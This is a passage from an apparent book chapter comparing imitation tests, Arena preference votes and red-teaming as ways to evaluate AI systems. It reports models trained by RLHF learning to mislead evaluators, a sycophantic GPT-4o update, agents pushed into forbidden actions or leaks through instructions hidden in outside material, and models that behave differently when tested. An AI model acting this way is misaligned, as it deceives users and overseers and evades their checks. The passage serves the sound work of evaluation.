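If ability can hurt a machine that imitates people, it might be more useful when the machine imitates something closer to its own level. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky and colleagues had nine models available in April 2026 play 2,160 games of their basic test, in which the judge has to tell a copy of itself from a model that imitates it.

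Each model received two scores. The fooling score is the share of games in which the other eight models accepted the model's imitation of them. The judging score is the model's accuracy as a judge. The table compares the average of the two scores with the models' ranking on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from standard benchmarks.

| Model | Fooling | Judging | Average | Rank by average | Rank on the index |
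|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 81.0% | 76.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 77.2% | 74.7% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 55.0% | 72.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 68.0% | 70.8% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.5% | 56.8% | 65.6% | 5 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.5% | 57.8% | 57.1% | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 49.5% | 44.8% | 47.1% | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.5% | 51.3% | 45.4% | 8 | 8 |
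| Ministral 8B | 38.0% | 51.0% | 44.5% | 9 | 9 |

The two orders are almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (identical orders would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0). This is the best evidence so far that success in imitation games can track ability, and nobody had to write test questions to get it.

However, a pass in the usual sense corresponds to the fooling score alone, which has a rank correlation of only 0.73 with the index, compared with 0.78 for the judging score alone. Much of the close agreement therefore comes from testing each model as both an imitator and a judge, which tests of machines against people don't do.

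A single biased judge can substantially change the scores. As a judge, GPT-5.4 answered "different model" nearly every time. It caught 75 of 78 imitations by Gemini and Opus, but it also rejected 32 of 39 genuine copies of itself. Because it judged the other models' imitations but not its own, this bias raised its fooling score relative to theirs. Without GPT-5.4 as a judge, Gemini and Opus would each have a fooling score of about 82 per cent, and GPT-5.4's lead would be about half as large.

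The samples are small: most pairs of models played 25 games, so a result near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A model's fooling score combines at least 200 games and has a margin of up to 7 points. The experiment clearly separates Gemini from Ministral, but it can't establish the order of the top three or of the bottom three. With only nine models, a clear split between strong and weak ones is enough to produce a high rank correlation.

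Mitropolsky and colleagues also varied the number of questions for five pairs. When Gemini imitated Opus, Opus was right 40 per cent of the time after one question and 90 per cent after three or more. Gemini improved similarly when judging Opus. Ministral, the weakest model on the index, accepted nearly all of Gemini's imitations however many questions it asked, so extra questions apparently help only a judge that can use them well.

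These figures also come from few games. In the main experiment, Opus could ask unlimited questions but caught Gemini in only 22 of 40 games. The limit on questions may have led it to keep asking when it would otherwise have stopped, or the 90 per cent may be partly luck.

### Style and hard questions

The models may have been recognising one another's style instead of measuring ability. Mitropolsky and colleagues found questions about identity, style or similar signs, such as how the partner felt about being an AI, in 88.5 per cent of the games whose questions they could classify. Questions about mathematics, science, coding or facts appeared in 62.6 per cent of those games, but only 7.2 per cent had such questions without any about identity, style or similar signs.

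To find out how much style mattered, the researchers forbade some judges to use identity or style and required them to ask at least one question that tested a skill. In another version, they also told the judges to ask the hardest questions whose answers they could check. The table shows how often Opus caught three imitators.

| Imitator | Original instructions | No style or identity | No style, hard questions |
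|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 of 40 | 1 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Ministral 8B | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 |

Opus had evidently been identifying Gemini by its style. When it could no longer do so, it accepted almost every imitation. Gemini is about as capable as Opus, so a test of ability alone should have trouble separating them, and this result isn't necessarily a defect. Opus still identified Ministral, a much weaker model, nearly every time.

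Qwen ranks well below Opus on the index, but when Opus could not judge by style, it failed to identify Qwen in 18 of 25 games. The skill questions Opus chose were too easy to reveal the difference in ability. When Opus was told to ask harder questions, it identified Qwen more than twice as often. Neither model had changed, but the linking premise was false for Qwen's weaknesses in the first version of the test and closer to true in the second.

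Hard questions did not help every judge. Gemini caught Qwen in 22 of 25 games without style, but in only 15 after being told to ask hard questions. A question can be so hard that the judge's own copy also gets it wrong, or both models may happen to answer it correctly. A good test of ability needs questions near the level of difficulty where the two witnesses differ, which the judge usually doesn't know. Benchmark designers, by contrast, can try their questions on many systems beforehand.

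Familiarity with the target matters too. Opus caught Gemini imitating it when Gemini had no chance to question a copy of Opus before the game. When Gemini could ask at least one question, its imitation succeeded every time in a small set of trials, though it was no more intelligent than before. In other pairs the preparation made the imitation worse, because the imitator sometimes caricatured what it had seen. Mitropolsky and colleagues accept that the scores may reflect several abilities and don't show that the game measures general intelligence.

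### Abilities that a win demonstrates directly

Some conclusions need no linking premise. If interrogators usually take GPT-4.5 for the human, then it can pass as human with similar interrogators under the same rules. The game measures exactly this ability, so a win rate above 50 per cent poses no problem for this conclusion.

A pass also shows that a model can deceive people when instructed to. Jones and Bergen describe the test as an exacting measure of a model's ability to make people falsely believe it is a person. Each time GPT-4.5 won, it had deceived someone, as instructed in its prompt.

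A pass is also good evidence that a machine can hold a short conversation. To pass, it has to understand ordinary messages, stay on the subject and remember what it said a minute ago, because an interrogator would notice almost at once if it failed at any of these. ELIZA often fails at them, and interrogators usually identified it as a machine.

Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain a win in the three-party game, because the machine must seem more human than a real person who is also trying to seem human. This is true, but how human a witness seems depends on what the interrogator pays attention to. GPT-4.5 did better than people at what these interrogators noticed. Their most common reasons for a verdict were linguistic style (27 per cent) and conversational flow (23 per cent), and far fewer mentioned knowledge or reasoning.

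They also suggest that such models could take over parts of jobs that consist of short conversations with strangers. The games support this only for the conversation itself. A customer who calls about a refund also wants to receive the right amount, and none of the interrogators checked whether the models could get something like that right.

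## Preference votes between AI systems

Preference evaluations collect people's judgments of whether an answer helps. A customer who wants a refund, for example, cares about this but may not care who or what wrote the answer. The best-known preference evaluation is Arena, a website that researchers opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. By June 2026, it had more than ten million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

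*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which a user types any prompt and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The user can continue the conversation with both before voting for one of them, for "tie" or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* explains that votes users cast after seeing the names do not count towards the ranking.

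### From votes to ratings

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking players who meet in pairs. If model A has the rating R_A and model B has R_B, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A computer calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every model would change nothing. Two models can have a rating difference even if voters never compared them directly. If A is 100 points ahead of B, and B is 100 points ahead of C, the formula predicts that A wins 64 per cent of its votes against B and 76 per cent against C, though voters' actual preferences may not be this consistent.

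If A leads by 20 points, the exponent is −20/400, or −0.05. Since 10^−0.05 is about 0.891, A's chance of winning is 1/1.891, or about 53 per cent. It takes many votes to tell such a small lead from a coin toss. As with interrogators who guess, the standard error over *n* votes is 0.5/√*n*, and the usual test requires a result at least 1.96 standard errors away from one half. A's expected share is 2.88 percentage points above one half, so

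1.96 × 0.5/√*n* = 0.0288,

which gives an *n* of about 1,160. Even with that many votes, A's lead would pass the test only about half the time, because A will do worse than expected in about half of all samples. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the lead takes about 2,400 votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard.

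According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model ranked first by removing two of 57,477 votes. In both votes, the leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Under the rating formula, such a defeat is very unlikely, so it lowers the leader's rating more than an ordinary loss would. This is a good reason to ignore small rating gaps between the top models, but it does not suggest that the first and fortieth models might be equally good.

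### "Which is better?" and "which is which?"

An imitation game asks which witness is which. A preference vote asks which answer is better, and neither model has to imitate anyone.

A preference vote can show that two systems differ. If voters prefer A's answer to B's 64 per cent of the time, someone who guesses that the preferred answer came from A will be right 64 per cent of the time. But an even vote does not show that the systems are alike. If A always answered in verse and B always answered in prose, and half of the voters preferred verse and half preferred prose, the systems would have the same rating, although any reader could tell them apart every time.

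A tie means only that the voter didn't prefer either answer enough to vote for it. Arena acknowledges in its account of automated voting that both answers may have been strong or both may have been weak. The "both are bad" button is supposed to separate these cases, but what counts as bad changes as voters become harder to please.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters' standards changed much more than their preferences between models. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. But in 2024, when the data were densest, the stronger model's share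 of votes that picked a winner stayed level.

A buyer cannot tell from a rating whether a model is good enough. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on the site in August 2024 would score about 78 per cent against an average one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 rating points. But the share of "both are bad" votes across the site was 19.4 per cent at the start and 20.6 per cent at the end.

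Models with very different abilities can also have equal ratings. Suppose one model, Penny, writes better letters and wins 80 per cent of the votes on them, while another, Quentin, is better at tax calculations and wins 80 per cent of the votes on those. If half of the prompts ask for letters and half for tax calculations, each model wins half of the votes and they have the same rating. An accountant could not tell from the ratings that Quentin is the better choice.

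If the share of letters rises to 70 per cent, Penny wins 62 per cent of the votes (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) and leads by 85 points, although neither model has changed. Chiang and colleagues found a similar contrast between real models when they compared GPT-4 with Meta's Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts per topic, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97 per cent of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53 per cent on film recommendations.

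Votes also do not measure how much worse the losing answer was. A slightly stiff letter and a tax calculation that gets the user fined each count as one lost vote.

### Length, layout and tone

Voters respond to an answer's style as well as its content. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, tried to separate the two by adding four features to the rating calculation: answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it measured the difference between two answers relative to their total, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens counted as much further apart than answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then estimated the models' ratings and the effects of style together.

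Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while each of the other features had 0.031 or less. If LMSYS measured the features in standard deviations, as is usual, a model with a length advantage of one standard deviation would win about 56 per cent of votes against an equally strong model. That is equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points, more than twice the lead in the example above.

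After the correction, the top model stayed first, but Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th place to 18th, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Arena later added emojis and tone to its analysis. A Gemini model labelled the tone of each answer from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers won 64 per cent of their votes against neutral ones and 78 per cent against negative ones. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, winning 54 per cent of their votes. Arena suspects this is because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun, then vote for the answer that does.

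These corrections do not necessarily show which answers were better. A long answer may have won because it explained the reasoning, in which case correcting for length removes credit the model deserved. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposes randomised trials, in which voters could, for example, see the same content at different lengths.

A correction also works only for biases somebody has thought to look for. In May 2026, Arena started counting votes from comparisons it had inserted into ordinary chats. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records two new biases in these votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model the user had been talking to.

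### Answers that voters cannot check

A voter who can't judge the content of two answers has to choose on some other basis. Suppose that one answer is right and the other is wrong but more polished. If the voter notices the error, the right answer wins. If not, it wins only 30 per cent of the time. The right answer's share of the votes is then

*c* + 0.3 × (1 − *c*),

where *c* is the probability that the voter notices the error. When voters notice 80 per cent of errors, the right answer wins 86 per cent of the votes. When they notice only 20 per cent, it wins 44 per cent. If every prompt were like this, a model that was always right would then be rated about 42 points *below* one that was always wrong. These figures are invented, but they show how a vote that works well on easy questions can favour the worse model on hard ones. The linking premise fails for correctness once the voters can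 no longer check it.

Chiang and colleagues compared ordinary users' votes with those of graduate students at Berkeley, who served as experts. The students rejudged battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models and spent three to five minutes on each, checking facts with a search engine. Users agreed with the individual experts in 73 to 83 per cent of battles. The two experts agreed with each other in 90 per cent of battles involving one of the weaker models and 79 per cent of those involving the other. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

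Agreement of 73 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than Llama-2-13b. It won 81 per cent of the users' votes and 89 per cent of the first expert's. Ignoring ties, two people voting independently at those rates would agree about 75 per cent of the time. In the other three comparisons between users and experts, agreement was 5 to 12 percentage points higher than independent voting would produce. So individual votes were a rather poor guide to which of the same two answers an expert would prefer. But users and experts all preferred GPT-4-Turbo overall, which is the judgment a leaderboard is supposed to get right.

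Expertise does not entirely stop judges from favouring style over accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had ordinary people, experts and language models rate answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Evaluators increasingly use AI judges because they are faster and cheaper than people. Feuer and colleagues (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. The judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following.

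Arena has trained its own AI voter on millions of human votes. For models released after its training data ended in April 2026, its ranking correlated with the ranking from live votes at more than 0.98. It also predicted human votes 8 to 10 per cent more accurately than general-purpose AI judges such as GPT-5. Both results measure how well the voter predicts people's preferences. Because it was trained to do this, it probably also reproduces their mistakes, including their preference for polished wrong answers.

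In July 2026, Arena reported only a weak positive correlation between models' scores from votes and their scores for factual accuracy, which was checked separately. A model can get a perfect accuracy score by refusing to say anything informative, which voters rightly dislike, so the weak correlation doesn't show that voters are indifferent to the truth.

### Training for approval

The problem gets worse when developers train a model to win approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's judgments supply a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that when this reward was an imperfect guide to correctness, the trained models became better at persuading human evaluators even when their answers were wrong.

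To find out whether the reward was responsible, the researchers repeated the training but rewarded the models only for answering a question correctly or writing a program that passed every test. The models gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose much less than it had under the imperfect reward. On the question-answering task, the explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. On the programming task, evaluators' confidence predicted more accurately than before whether the program worked.

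The same kind of training did much less harm when the reward was accurate, which is strong evidence that the reward caused the problem. The comparison also shows that approval and correctness can move in different directions. Someone who looked only at approval would have preferred the models that had learnt to persuade.

Voters may also approve of behaviour that they can plainly see but that is bad for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

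OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy under control. Before the launch, standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the update based on the users' response, began withdrawing it three days later, and later called the launch "the wrong call".

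The experts were right in this case, but their warning was vague, and OpenAI does not say how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be harmless. The case is better evidence of the limits of user ratings than of the experts' reliability. People who rate a reply immediately can report whether they enjoyed it, but they cannot yet know whether an impulsive decision it encouraged will go badly. OpenAI has since said it will let such concerns block a launch even when user tests are positive.

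### Competing for the top of the leaderboard

A developer can also tailor a model to voters by testing several versions on Arena and releasing the most popular one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million battles and 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and that developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

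A developer that tests many versions can get a higher score through luck. Even if all the versions are equally good, some will by chance get more favourable votes than they deserve, and the developer can pick one of those. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but describe its size inconsistently. They give about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary in the paper, and about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text.

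In its reply, Arena objected that the simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. In Arena's own analysis, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes produced a gain of about 11 points. A rough calculation supports Arena's lower figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical versions would on average score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points.

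Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real leaderboard. They submitted one Cohere model twice under different names, and it received scores of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly answered that the two scores agreed within their margins of error, which were about 20 points each way. But a developer who can keep only the higher of two scores still gains from such chance variation.

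Any advantage gained by luck disappears once new users vote on the released model. The gain lasts longer when a developer has chosen a version that really does suit Arena's voters. Arena argues in *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical comment on the simulation, that this is not a flaw, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. That argument is fair if "best" means best liked, but less convincing if readers take the ranking as a measure of general ability.

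The version of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick on the Arena leaderboard was experimental and differed from the one the public could download. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then arranged to test the public version.

Access to Arena's data may also help a developer learn what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of the data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 per cent. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70 per cent, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The benefit on other tasks was limited.

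Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain in live votes. Singh and colleagues anticipated this objection and cited a 98.6 per cent correlation between ArenaHard and live Arena rankings. But that correlation is for models in general and might not hold for one trained on Arena data. The experiment still shows that a model can become much better at satisfying one kind of judge while improving little elsewhere.

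Arena's April 2026 policy lets any developer test several versions privately. If one of them is later released, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This largely corrects for lucky scores, but not for developers choosing the version that best suits voters' taste, and only the developer sees the scores of abandoned versions. Willison argues that keeping those scores private hides useful evidence about how well companies are doing. Arena also sells evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in keeping them happy.

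### The case for votes

Votes have advantages that are hard to get in other ways. Users ask their own questions. The data Chiang and colleagues analysed covered more than 100 languages and about 600 topic clusters, none much larger than 1 per cent of the total. New prompts arrive every day, so a developer cannot train a model on the answers beforehand, as can happen with a fixed set of questions. The votes are also cheap to collect because people cast them in return for free access to the models.

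Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their voters were probably enthusiasts and researchers, whose prompts may not resemble those of ordinary users. A rival leaderboard tries to solve this by occasionally asking people to compare two answers during their normal conversations. It also corrects for length, formatting and loading time, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

Style probably isn't most of what users care about. In a study of demand for language models, the economist Elhadi Caoui attributes 61 per cent of the average user's welfare gain to improvements in the models' intelligence, and 71 per cent for coding. Correcting for style moved some models a long way on the 2024 leaderboard, but most of the leading ones stayed near the top.

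For some purposes, a developer mainly needs to know what people like. If a company wants a model to suggest pet names, and its customers resemble Arena's voters, the voters' preferences are nearly all the evidence it needs. The linking premise is almost true by definition when the property being measured is how much voters like an answer, since a difference they don't notice can't affect how much they like it.

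A company that wants a model to calculate refunds also has to check the amounts. Arena has added leaderboards that take factual errors into account. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that these leaderboards check answers for errors directly, whereas the style correction only estimates how much presentation influenced the vote. Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents by what happens during a task, such as whether the user downloads the finished file or has to ask again. In October 2026 it added an index that tracks unauthorised actions and false claims to have completed the work.

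## Red-teaming compared with imitation tests and preference votes

Arena's index of unauthorised actions records failures that occur while people use an agent for their own work. A dangerous failure may be too rare to show up this way, or it may harm the first person who discovers it. Red-teamers look for such failures deliberately, by deciding what would count as bad behaviour and then searching for an input or situation that produces it.

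Let *x* be a situation that someone could put the system in, and let *r*(*x*) be the probability that the system fails in it. Ordinary use reveals the average of *r*(*x*), weighted by how often each situation comes up. A benchmark measures the average over a fixed list of tasks. Red-teamers look for any *x* at which *r*(*x*) is high, however rarely it comes up.

Suppose a system always fails on one kind of request and no other, and that kind makes up one in a million of its users' messages. Its average failure rate is one in a million, but its highest rate on any kind of request is 100%. A benchmark of a thousand typical messages would almost certainly miss the failure, while a red-teamer who suspected it could confirm it with a single message.

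OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly distinguishes "maximum elicitation", which means looking for the strongest performance or the worst failure that a system can produce within a set budget, from running every system through the same standard set-up. The standard set-up is better for comparing systems because the testers' ingenuity has less effect on the scores.

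### One exercise from start to finish

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition to make AI agents break their rules. It ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and was the largest of its kind at the time.

The organisers began by choosing the harms. They wrote 44 scenarios, each with a job for the agent, some simulated tools, a forbidden outcome and criteria for deciding whether it had occurred. In one scenario, the agent shops for a user identified to it as 14, and the tester tries to make it buy a gun. In another, the tester tries to obtain another patient's medical records.

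Almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents over four weeks, and the organisers added new scenarios every week. The agents ran on 22 models, some of them unreleased, and participants did not know which model they were attacking. The organisers offered $171,800 in prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model.

The search was adaptive because participants saw the result of each attempt immediately and could change their approach before the next one. An AI system graded the attempts, and participants who disagreed could appeal to experts from the British and American governments' AI safety institutes.

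Finally, developers fix what the testers found, and testers must search again because a fix may block only the exact inputs they reported. Zou and colleagues made part of this repeat testing easier by selecting 4,700 successful attacks to try on later models.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about once in 29. Every model failed repeatedly. The average success rate per session, which could include several attempts, was 12.7 per cent overall, 17.1 per cent for leaks of confidential information and 15.9 per cent for forbidden actions.

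Testers got the agents to take a forbidden action in 4.2 per cent of sessions by writing to them directly, and in 36.8 per cent by placing the attack in outside material that the agents were reading. Someone who tested these agents only by talking to them, as an interrogator does, would have missed the attacks that succeeded most often.

These figures measure how agents behave when motivated people attack them, so an ordinary customer would see far fewer failures. They are also an imperfect way to rank the models. OpenAI's o3 was added late in the competition, after participants had had weeks of practice, and Zou and colleagues note that this may have inflated its failure rate.

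More capable models were not reliably harder to break. GPT-4.5, which imitated people best in Jones and Bergen's games, is much larger than GPT-4o and does better on capability benchmarks, but Zou and colleagues did not find it correspondingly more robust.

When Zou and colleagues tried the selected attacks on 19 models, a single attempt produced violations for 20 to 60 per cent of the targeted behaviours, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 attempts, most models had failed on nearly all of them. The researchers had chosen attacks that had already worked, so new attacks would succeed less often. But the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition, so the failures were not limited to the models on which people had discovered them.

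### Finding a failure and finding nothing

One confirmed failure proves that the failure is possible. When testers find no failure, they have shown only that they could not find one with the access they had and the effort they made. Concluding that the system is safe also requires assuming that these testers would have found any failure of the kind they were looking for.

The competition shows how easily that premise can be false. If each attempt had the average chance of success, a tester who gave up after 20 attempts would have had about a 50% chance of finding nothing. The real chances varied widely between testers and targets, so some testers could have searched much longer without success.

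Red-teamers can underestimate security flaws if they stop too early. In July 2025, experts from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They initially thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they built an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

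Effort also affects how capable a system appears. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result was a lower bound on what the model could do.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that every test, including a set of red-teaming exercises, covers a finite number of interactions, so it can expose violations among them but cannot rule out others elsewhere. A search that finds no violations still provides some evidence. If a team has broken ten similar systems and fails to break the eleventh with the same access and effort, the eleventh is probably harder to break. Statisticians can also use a run of trials without failures to put an upper limit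 on the failure rate, but only for situations sampled in the same way, and attackers do not choose their situations at random.

A positive result is also limited, because it shows that a failure can happen but not how often it will. OpenAI recommends matching the testers' resources to those of the attackers the safeguards are meant to stop, because testers with too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is. A low success rate can still be serious if attempts take little effort. At one success in 29 attempts, an attacker who can automate the attempts can expect to succeed quickly.

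### Testing before release

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes their warning that nobody knows whether current safeguards will be good enough for more capable systems.

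Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* reports that tests before release increasingly failed to reflect how systems behaved afterwards. One reason, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, is that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

Red-teaming can narrow the evaluation gap because testers aren't limited to a fixed list of questions. But before release they can try only situations they think of and can set up. After release, customers connect the system to their own files and software, and far more people have a reason to attack it.

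### Access for outside evaluators

A developer can make a search that finds no problems more informative by giving outsiders a better chance of finding them. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators know about its systems and what the company knows.

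Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the withheld information. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need its approval to publish.

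Redactions can remove much of the evidence from a published report. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in a separate project that did not involve red-teaming. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that the details could help other companies go faster.

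OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert developers' methods for aligning and controlling them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the claims that Apollo will assess, one of which is that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion. This is a null result, so the evidence for it is limited by how thorough the search for subversion was.

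In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce gives the pilot's terms. Its staff get six weeks with a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant further access. It can also request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's.

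OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

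Some restrictions on publication are sensible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which also keeps attackers from exploiting them first. But redactions weaken a null result more than a confirmed failure. Readers learn something important from a report that a model leaked medical records, even without the details, but when evaluators report finding nothing, readers need to know what they tried, for how long and with what access. Transluce and Apollo can disclose how restrictions affected their conclusions, which helps readers decide how much weight to give a null result.

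### The three methods side by side

In the table, a positive result means the judge found a difference, a preference or a failure. A machine "passes" an imitation test when the result is null.

| | Imitation test | Preference vote | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which witness is the machine? | Which answer is better? | Can anyone make this system fail in this way? |
| Judge | An interrogator, often without expertise | The user who wrote the prompt | A tester who searches, and a grader who applies written criteria |
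| Judge's incentive | To be right, sometimes for a bonus | Free use of the models, with no reward for checking | Often pay or prizes for finding failures |
| What the system is told | To pass as human, often with a persona | Usually just the user's request | Its normal job and rules |
| A positive result supports | The witnesses differ somehow, perhaps trivially | These voters prefer one system's answers to these prompts | This failure is possible under these conditions |
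| A null result supports | These judges could not pick out the machine in these conversations | The systems are about equally popular on these prompts | These testers found no such failure with this access and effort |
| Typical way of being fooled | Slang, typos and a likeable character | Length, polish and flattery | A search that is too weak, or a system that behaves better during tests |

Suppose an assistant called Nell answers customers' questions for a chain of pharmacies and can order repeat prescriptions. Nell has one dangerous fault: if a customer has two prescriptions for the same drug under different brand names, it usually orders both, and the customer gets a double dose. This happens in one conversation in 20,000, or five times a day if Nell has 100,000 conversations a day.

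Nell first plays 1,000 imitation games, and interrogators identify it correctly in 503. This would satisfy even the strict equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points. The interrogators learned that Nell chats like a person, but they could not have found the fault, because Nell had no prescriptions to order during the games.

The company then collects 3,000 votes from customers who compare Nell with a rival assistant, and Nell wins 60 per cent of them. The chance that at least one of these votes involved a double order is only about 14 per cent. If one did, the customer may well have voted for Nell because it dealt with both prescriptions so quickly.

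Finally, a pharmacist spends a day trying to make Nell supply an unsafe dose, using a copy that sends its orders to a dummy pharmacy. She tries confusing units, children's weights and early repeats without success, and then remembers that patients often don't realise that two brands contain the same drug. She requests two such brands, and Nell orders both. She tests 50 more pairs, and Nell orders both brands in 45 cases.

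The company makes Nell compare active ingredients before ordering. The pharmacist repeats her 50 tests and gets no double orders, but she keeps searching and finds that Nell still misses a painkiller in a cold remedy. If she had stopped after the 50 tests, the company might have announced that it had solved the problem of double doses.

Her search also cannot detect needless refusals. A version of Nell that refused every order would pass all her tests, because it would never supply an unsafe dose. Customers would notice the refusals at once and vote for the rival.

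### Isn't a hostile interrogator already a red-teamer?
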